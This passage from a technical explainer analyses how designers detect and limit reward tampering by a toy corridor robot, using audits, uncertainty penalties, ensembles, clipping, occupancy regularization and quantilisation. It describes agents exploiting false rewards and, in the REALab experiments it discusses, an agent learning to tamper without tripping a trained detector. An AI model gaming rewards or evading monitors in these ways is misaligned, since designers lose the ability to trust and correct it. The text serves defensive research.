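Suppose the designers can audit any step by having someone watch the camera recording and write down the intended reward, but they don't have the resources to audit every step. If they audit a random fraction $p$ of steps, the chance of catching at least one of $n$ false readings is $1 - (1-p)^n$.

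| Share of steps audited | Audits per 100,000 steps | Chance of catching one false reading | Steps in cell 3 until detection is 99% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 0.1% | 4,603 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 1% | 459 |
| 5% | 5,000 | 5% | 90 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 10% | 44 |

Random audits are a poor way to catch the accident, because it usually produces a single false reading. If the designers audit 1% of steps and accidents are about 58,000 steps apart, they would wait 5.8 million steps on average to catch one, and the robot would have changed its plan long before then. But once the robot has settled in cell 3, every step there is another chance to catch the tampering. Detection is then 99% likely within 459 steps, or 473 allowing for the 3% of steps the robot spends elsewhere.

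With the same effort, the designers can audit one random step in each block of 100. A robot that never leaves cell 3 is then certain to fail an audit within 199 steps.

Random audits that find no discrepancies are only weak evidence that the replay buffer is safe. After 1,000 such audits, the designers can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of readings are false. A buffer of 100,000 readings could still contain almost 300 false ones, and one can be enough to change the robot's plan.

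To catch the accident, the designers should audit every reading that differs from the head's prediction by more than 1, as the first reading in cell 3 does. While the robot is cleaning, this adds only about two audits per 100,000 steps, though a head that fails to predict many real but rare rewards would require more. With the camera, the designers can tell a real new reward from a false one, which they can't do with the forecasts in MCVL.

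The audit has to come before the update. With squared error, the gap between the reading and the prediction falls below 1 after 22 training passes, and later false readings no longer trigger an audit. The robot should therefore keep a surprising reading out of the replay buffer until the audit is complete. It should also record the prediction error when the reading arrives, because nobody can recover it from the retrained head.

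Random audits and audits triggered by large prediction errors work best together. A fault that inflates the reward gradually may never produce a large prediction error, and a head that learned the false reward before auditing began will not produce one either. Random audits can catch both because they do not depend on the prediction.

### What to do when a check fails

A disagreement does not prove tampering. Atinafu and Cohen ran control agents that changed nothing, and the reported score still differed from the trusted one in 7 of 120 episodes with one model and 4 of 120 with the other. They call a mismatch inconclusive unless there is other evidence of interference. The corridor's designers should pause online updates at the first disagreement and repeat the measurement. If the second measurement confirms the fault, they should take these steps:

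1. **Stop the robot.** Every further step in cell 3 adds another false reading.
2. **Quarantine the data.** The designers should remove suspect rewards from training but keep them for diagnosis. The suspect period starts at the first false reading, which may be much earlier than the failed audit. With uniform replay and a buffer of 100,000, the robot takes more than 80,000 steps to change its plan after about 1% of accidents.
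3. **Restore earlier networks.** The reward head, value function and policy should all come from before the first false reading, as should any slowly updated copy of the value function. Saved versions therefore have to go back at least 100,000 steps. The world model learned from real moves and could stay, but in Dreamer an old head may not work with a newer world model, so the designers should restore both or retrain the head on clean data.
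4. **Close the route.** They can repair the channel or block the way into cell 3. Otherwise the next accident will start the process again. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) applies this approach to language-model agents, repairing the code that assigns reward without changing the agents. It then tests the repair against stronger agents that played no part in it.
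5. **Test the repair and the check.** With updates off, the designers can drive the robot into cell 3 and confirm that the channel and the camera both give 0. They should also plant a known fault in a copy of the corridor to see whether the audits catch it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) uses planted exploits in this way, so that a program can tell for certain whether an agent has used one.

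### How checks go wrong

Good checks can be too expensive to use often. Kumar and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a trading firm and alters the function that calculates the firm's profit. Selling everything would expose the fraud, because assets recorded as worth $1 million might sell for only $10. But regular sales on that scale are costly, so the firm finds out only after it has lost a great deal. Selling a small random sample would be a cheaper check, much like auditing 1% of the robot's steps.

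Shared parts are harder to notice. If the ceiling camera also supplies the picture from which the reward channel calculates the reward, one fault can falsify both, and they will still agree. If a third of possible faults affect both channels, even auditing every step will miss that third. The designers can look for such links by feeding a known false value into the reward channel and confirming that the camera's result stays the same. They should also check whether the robot can block the camera's view.

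An agent can also pass a check for the wrong reason. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* scores its agents on both an observed and a hidden reward. In a task about letting a supervisor interrupt the agent, the paper attributes high hidden scores to agents misunderstanding the environment. Similarly, a corridor robot that has never reached cell 3 will pass every audit.

Checks can also stop working once the agent trains against them. The tampering detector in the REALab experiments was a network trained on labelled examples, and it detected every episode with tampering when tested on an agent that was not in its training data. Uesato and colleagues then used it while training an agent. They subtracted a penalty when the detector indicated possible tampering, and ended the episode when its estimated probability of tampering exceeded 50%. The agent learned to move the two blocks of a register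 alternately, a little at a time, and tampered without triggering the 50% cut-off in 46% of episodes.

They suggest using a detector to decide whether to deploy an agent. This is safer, but if the designers keep adjusting and retraining until an agent passes, they may select one that evades the detector. At least one check should therefore stay out of both training and selection. In the MONA loan task, the monitor's penalty was close to zero even though the agent trained by ordinary RL was using nationality. Farquhar and colleagues revealed this with a separate test. When they changed only the nationality in each application, the agent's decisions became much less accurate.

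Correcting the training data raises the same issue. If the designers replace the false 10 with the audited 0 and train on it, the reward head will learn the right value, but the camera will become part of the reward channel and they will need another source to check it.

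## Limiting how far the agent trusts or pursues a surprising reward

Designers who can't independently check a reward reading can still limit how the agent acts on it once accepted. They can subtract a penalty for uncertainty, cap the reward, keep the agent close to a policy they trust, or have it choose at random among good options instead of taking the best. All four are forms of conservatism that also limit the agent's pursuit of some genuine rewards.

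### A penalty for uncertainty

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and cannot test its predictions by acting. Its planner may therefore exploit errors that nothing will correct. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, reduce this risk by scoring each imagined step as

$$\tilde{r}(s,a) = \hat{r}(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a),$$

where $\hat{r}$ is the predicted reward, $u$ estimates the model's error and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. They train several networks, each of which predicts the next state and reward together with a margin of error, and use the largest margin as $u$.

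*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses a hard cutoff instead. A step counts as known and keeps its full reward if the model is guaranteed to predict the action's result accurately. Any other step sends the imagined agent to a halt state, where it receives a large penalty forever.

An agent that is pessimistic in this way can still learn new behaviour. Yu and colleagues used their method to train an agent on recordings of a simulated cheetah running, with a new reward for jumping. The agent's average return was 4,017, while the best recorded episode would have earned 1,809 under the new reward.

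However, the theory behind both methods deals with uncertainty about where an action leads. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that both methods assume a known reward function. If the penalty covered only uncertainty about movement, cell 3 would soon look safe, because "stay" always leads back there and the world model learns this easily. Yu and colleagues suggest treating an unknown reward as part of the next state, so that $u$ covers errors in predicting the reward as well as the movement.

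Suppose the corridor robot has such a penalty, equal to $9.5/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ visits to cell 3, counting every step it begins there. It knows the other cells much better, so their penalties can be ignored. If the reward head has already fitted the reading of 10, the robot's choice in cell 0 depends on $n$ as follows:

| Visits to cell 3 | Penalty | Score per step | Robot in cell 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
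| 1 | 9.50 | 0.50 | keeps cleaning |
| 2 | 6.72 | 3.28 | leaves |
| 10 | 3.00 | 7.00 | leaves |
| 100 | 0.95 | 9.05 | leaves |

With the penalty, one accident is no longer enough to make the robot seek out cell 3. A score of 0.50 is also below the 0.90 at which a robot already in cell 3 would stay there, so the robot goes back to work. The penalty works until the second accident, which takes about 58,000 steps on average. In 7.5% of accidents it doesn't help, because a random action keeps the robot in cell 3 for a second reading straight away.

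The penalty may delay a genuine discovery far longer than a false one, because larger rewards overcome it sooner whether or not they are real. If cell 3 offered a real job worth 2 per step, the robot would need 75 visits, or about four million steps of ordinary exploration, before the score passed 0.90 and the robot stayed in the cell. A penalty ten times as large would hold off the false reward of 10 for 109 visits, but the genuine reward of 2 for about 7,500.

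Robotics experiments show a similar drawback. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) combines a MOPO-style penalty with PPO. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) reproduced this setup with a model of the ANYmal-D walking robot. A stronger penalty brought imagined returns closer to simulated ones, but it also lowered the imagined task reward.

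### Why several reward heads come to agree

Designers often measure uncertainty by training several predictors, called an ensemble, and checking how much they disagree. Suppose an ensemble of five reward heads starts with predictions of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 for cell 3, and all five train on the same reading of 10. With squared error and a step size of 0.1, each pass moves every head a tenth of the way to 10, which shrinks the differences between them by a tenth.

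A cautious planner might use the average prediction minus the standard deviation. After two passes, the average is 1.9 and the standard deviation is 0.57, which leaves 1.33, and the robot goes. With a single head, it would also have gone after two passes, so subtracting the standard deviation doesn't delay it. Using the lowest of the five predictions delays it by only one pass.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain the general problem for language models that judge other models' answers. They split each judge's error into a part $c$ that all $J$ judges share and a part $u_j$ of its own. If these parts are independent, then

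$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{e}) = \operatorname{Var}(c) + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(u_j)}{J}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[D] = \frac{J-1}{J}\operatorname{Var}(u_j),$$

where $\bar{e}$ is the error of the average score and $D$ is the disagreement. More judges reduce only the individual part, and disagreement measures only that part. Afrin and Shihab also prove that the scores alone cannot reveal a shared error. Five heads that all predict 10 fit an intended reward of 10 with no error just as well as an intended reward of 0 with a shared error of 10.

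Experiments with language models support this. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues built ensembles of five reward models. The ensembles were more robust than single models, especially when their members were pretrained separately, but all the members shared some errors. Summaries became too short when training rewarded factual accuracy and too wordy when it rewarded general quality. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model trained on the combined judgement of several evaluators at first became more accurate on school mathematics problems. With further training, its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

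Giving the heads different data would preserve some disagreement. If each reading went to one of five heads at random and the planner used the lowest prediction, the robot would collect about 11 false readings on average before every head had received one. This would take roughly 600,000 steps, but the same delay would apply to genuine new rewards.

### Doubt in agents that keep learning

MOPO and MOReL are offline methods, but accidental reward tampering happens while an agent is still collecting experience. Yu and colleagues point out that such an agent often corrects its model by exploring where the model is wrong, and a strong penalty discourages that exploration.

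Some recent work on online world models limits the pursuit of high predicted rewards, and some encourages it. *Optimistic World Models* (2026) encourages exploration by pushing the model's predicted transitions towards outcomes with high reward. In the corridor example, that would make imagined routes to cell 3 look more reliable once the reward predictor had learned the false reward.

Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, add doubt instead. Their method works with Dreamer-type models and defines the doubt about a transition as

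$$u = \frac{W}{W + S},$$

where $S$ is the evidence the model has for that transition and $W$ is a constant, such as 2. The less doubt there is about a step, the more trust it gets, and trust multiplies along an imagined trajectory. When the agent chooses actions, rewards at the end of a doubtful route therefore count for little. In a navigation test, this cut the number of steps to the goal from 362 to 190.

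This doubt is about where an action leads, and it shrinks with experience. If each visit to cell 3 added one unit of evidence, doubt would fall from 67% after the first visit to 2% after 98. Training also gives more weight to the critic's value estimate at steps where doubt is high. This doesn't protect the agent if the critic has already learned from false rewards, as it can in the 2025 version of DreamerV3.

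Disagreement can also fail to reveal errors in the world model itself. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested ensembles of five predictors with Dreamer's type of world model on four simulated control tasks. Imagined trajectories that started in unfamiliar states tended to drift back to familiar ones. Disagreement then fell, even though the trajectories no longer matched what would have happened. Where the familiar states were also rewarding, the model overestimated returns. The same could happen with a robot that already spends 97% of its steps in cell 3, because the tampered state is both familiar and rewarding.

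### Clipping the reward

Clipping replaces every reading above a cap with the cap. No genuine reward in the corridor exceeds 1, so the designers can set the cap at 1, and the false 10 enters the buffer as 1. Settling in cell 3 is then worth 17.1 to a robot in cell 0, while cleaning is worth 20, so the robot does not go there. Unlike an uncertainty penalty, the cap does not weaken with repeated visits.

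The cap works less well once the robot has strayed and the head has learned the clipped value. A robot in cell 3 then stays there, and a robot in cell 2 heads for cell 3 (worth 19) instead of going back to clean (worth 18.05). Two random moves to the right are enough to cause an accident, which happens after about 1,600 steps on average. Random moves then take about 1,560 steps to return the robot to cell 1. The robot therefore spends about half its time in cell 3, compared with 97% without a cap.

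Genuine work can't produce a reading of 10 here, so it is better to discard the reading and alert someone than to change it to a believable 1.

The cap fails if honest work usually yields much less than the maximum reward. Suppose cleaning succeeds only half the time, averaging 0.5 per step, and the fault gives the maximum. Cleaning is then worth 10 and cell 3 is still worth 17.1, so the robot leaves for cell 3. This happens whenever honest work averages less than about 86% of the cap. In the 2017 corrupt-reward model of Everitt and colleagues, every reward already lies between 0 and 1, and a corrupt state that gives the maximum can still trap the agent.

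Clipping, like reducing rewards to their sign, hides differences between genuine rewards. If an agent's value function trains on stored rewards, the designers have to clip those rewards as well as the reward head's targets.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

Another approach compares the agent's behaviour with that of a policy its designers already trust. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, compare where the two policies spend their time. A policy's occupancy measure, $\mu_\pi(s,a)$, is the discounted share of steps on which it is in state $s$ and takes action $a$. Their method, occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO), maximizes

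$$J(\pi) - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{base}})}, \qquad \chi^2 = \sum_{s,a} \frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)^2}{\mu_{\text{base}}(s,a)} - 1.$$

$J$ is the discounted average of the observed reward per step, and $\mu_{\text{base}}$ is $\mu$ for the trusted policy. The sum becomes very large if the agent spends much of its time where the trusted policy would rarely take it.

A penalty on actions alone can miss this, because small changes in action may add up. One of their tests used a simulator of diabetes patients where the observed reward put too much weight on saving money on insulin. A policy that gave only slightly less insulin than the trusted one could still leave patients with glucose levels far outside the healthy range. The table gives the true reward in the diabetes simulator and in a version of the tomato-watering grid world.

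| Training | Diabetes (thousands) | Tomato watering |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy | −72.6 | 5.9 |
| No penalty | −599.0 | 2.4 |
| χ² penalty on actions | −74.8 | 6.2 |
| χ² penalty on occupancy | −47.6 | 9.2 |

These are medians of five runs at the best penalty weight for each method. Laidlaw and colleagues could identify those weights because they knew the true reward, which designers do not know in practice.

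In the corridor, suppose the trusted policy cleans cell 0 and explores with ε = 0.1. The square-root term is 0.33 for a robot that always cleans and about 780 for one that settles in cell 3. Cleaning then scores higher for any weight above about 0.01, even though cell 3 pays ten times as much. Laidlaw and colleagues' theory suggests

$$\lambda = \sigma\sqrt{1 - r^2},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the observed reward under the trusted policy and $r$ is its correlation with the intended reward. Here $r$ is 0.991 and $\lambda$ comes to 0.04, which is enough. The designers would have to estimate $r$, because they cannot observe the intended reward at every step.

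The theory gives a lower bound on how much the intended reward improves, but only for policies that stay within the states and actions the trusted policy sometimes uses. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, optimize the policy against the worst reward function that still has the assumed correlation, and report better worst-case returns than ORPO. The correlation does not constrain the reward in states and actions the trusted policy never uses, so their worst case there can be arbitrarily bad.

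### When no penalty weight works

The same penalty can block real improvements. Suppose the designers add a genuine job in cell 2 that gives a reward of 2 per step. A robot that goes there also departs far from the trusted policy, with a square-root term of about 226. It takes the job only if $\lambda$ is below 0.004, but it prefers the tampered cell to the job unless $\lambda$ is above 0.012, so no value of $\lambda$ makes the job its first choice.

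Opryshko and colleagues looked for this problem in their four grid worlds. They compared three policies: the safe one from pretraining (F), one that hacked the reward (H), and the Oracle, trained on the intended reward (O). With $J$ for a policy's observed return and $D$ for its divergence from the safe policy, the objective ranks the Oracle first only if

$$\frac{J_H - J_O}{D_H - D_O} < \lambda < \frac{J_O - J_F}{D_O}.$$

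This applies when the hacking policy is further from the safe policy than the Oracle is. If the hacking policy is closer and also has a higher observed return, no positive weight works. The table shows the percentage of ten training runs in which a suitable weight existed, for two ways of choosing actions and two measures of divergence.

| Action choice | Divergence | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
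|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | √χ² | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Softmax | KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| ε-greedy | √χ² | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| ε-greedy | KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

In Rocks and Diamonds, no run had a suitable weight. The 60% in Box Moving may be optimistic, because each run could need a different weight and designers would have to choose one in advance.

But the test ranked three finished policies and did not train any policy with the penalty. A policy between the safe one and the Oracle might have scored higher than all three and still improved on the safe one. This may partly explain why Laidlaw and colleagues got good results in their own tomato-watering task, where they trained with the penalty and used a different trusted policy.

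The choice of trusted policy matters as much as the weight. If the designers used random behaviour spread evenly over the corridor's 16 cell-action combinations as the trusted policy, the square-root term would be 3.9 for constant cleaning and 1.7 for settling in cell 3. Tampering would then have both the higher reward and the smaller penalty.

### Choosing at random among good options

Quantilisation makes the agent optimise less hard. In the simplest version that Everitt and colleagues analysed in 2017, the agent explores until it has visited every state. It then picks a state at random from those whose observed reward is at least $\delta$, goes there, and stays. The agent still tampers with its reward by accident while exploring, but the tampered state is only one of many it could pick.

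Suppose at most $q$ of $|\mathcal{S}|$ states are corrupt. With $\delta = 1 - \sqrt{q/|\mathcal{S}|}$, the average loss of true reward per step is at most

$$1 - \left(1 - \sqrt{q/|\mathcal{S}|}\right)^2.$$

If 0.1% of states are corrupt, the agent loses on average at most about 0.06 out of a possible 1. This limit rises to 0.19 when 1% are corrupt and 0.75 when 25% are. The average is taken over the agent's random choice of state, and an agent that happens to pick a corrupt state stays there for good.

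The result requires that the agent can reach every state and stay there, and that good states far outnumber corrupt ones. For example, at least half the states that might be corrupt must have a true reward of 0.5 or more. The corridor fails this condition because only cell 0 has a legitimate task. If rewards are scaled so that the false 10 becomes 1, cleaning earns 0.1, and cell 3 is the only state above the threshold of 0.5. With clipping, cleaning and tampering both earn the maximum, so the robot picks each half the time. With 99 legitimate tasks at the cap and one faulty cell, it would pick the faulty cell 1% of the time.

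Ordinary randomness doesn't have this effect. Everitt and colleagues describe a case with one action that leads to a good state and many that lead to a corrupt one. Softmax and ε-greedy agents spend nearly all their time in the corrupt state, while a quantilising agent picks each state with equal probability.

Choosing at random among good plans fails for a similar reason, because many of them may get their reward from the same place. About 11% of all ten-step action sequences from cell 0 reach cell 3 within six steps, and if the learned reward there is 10, each scores at least 7.35. Very few sequences that don't tamper score that high, so a planner that picked at random from the top 10% would almost certainly tamper.

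Everitt and colleagues therefore have their general version choose among policies that get their reward from different states. It must first estimate the value of every fixed policy, and they consider it impractical.

### Which limit to use

If the designers know the largest genuine reward, the easiest first step is to set that as a limit and discard any reading above it. The limit only partly protects against faults that produce readings within it, and it fails if honest work usually earns much less than the maximum.

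An occupancy penalty suits an agent whose trusted policy already works well and needs only small improvements. Before training the agent, the designers can build a copy of the task with a planted fault, then train one policy that exploits the fault and another on the intended reward. They can use Opryshko and colleagues' inequality to check whether any penalty weight separates the two policies. If none does, they need a better trusted policy or a different safeguard.

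An agent that has to discover new sources of reward will do better with an uncertainty penalty, as long as someone investigates surprising rewards while the penalty holds the agent back. The designers can make the penalty large enough to keep deterring the agent after several accidents, audit the first surprising reading, and remove the penalty by hand if the reward is genuine. The agent would then have to wait for one audit, instead of 75 visits, before pursuing the real job worth 2.

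Quantilisation is worth considering only for tasks with many separate ways to earn a good reward, such as a robot that can work at any of a hundred sites. For the corridor robot, the designers should discard every reading above 1 instead of using quantilisation.
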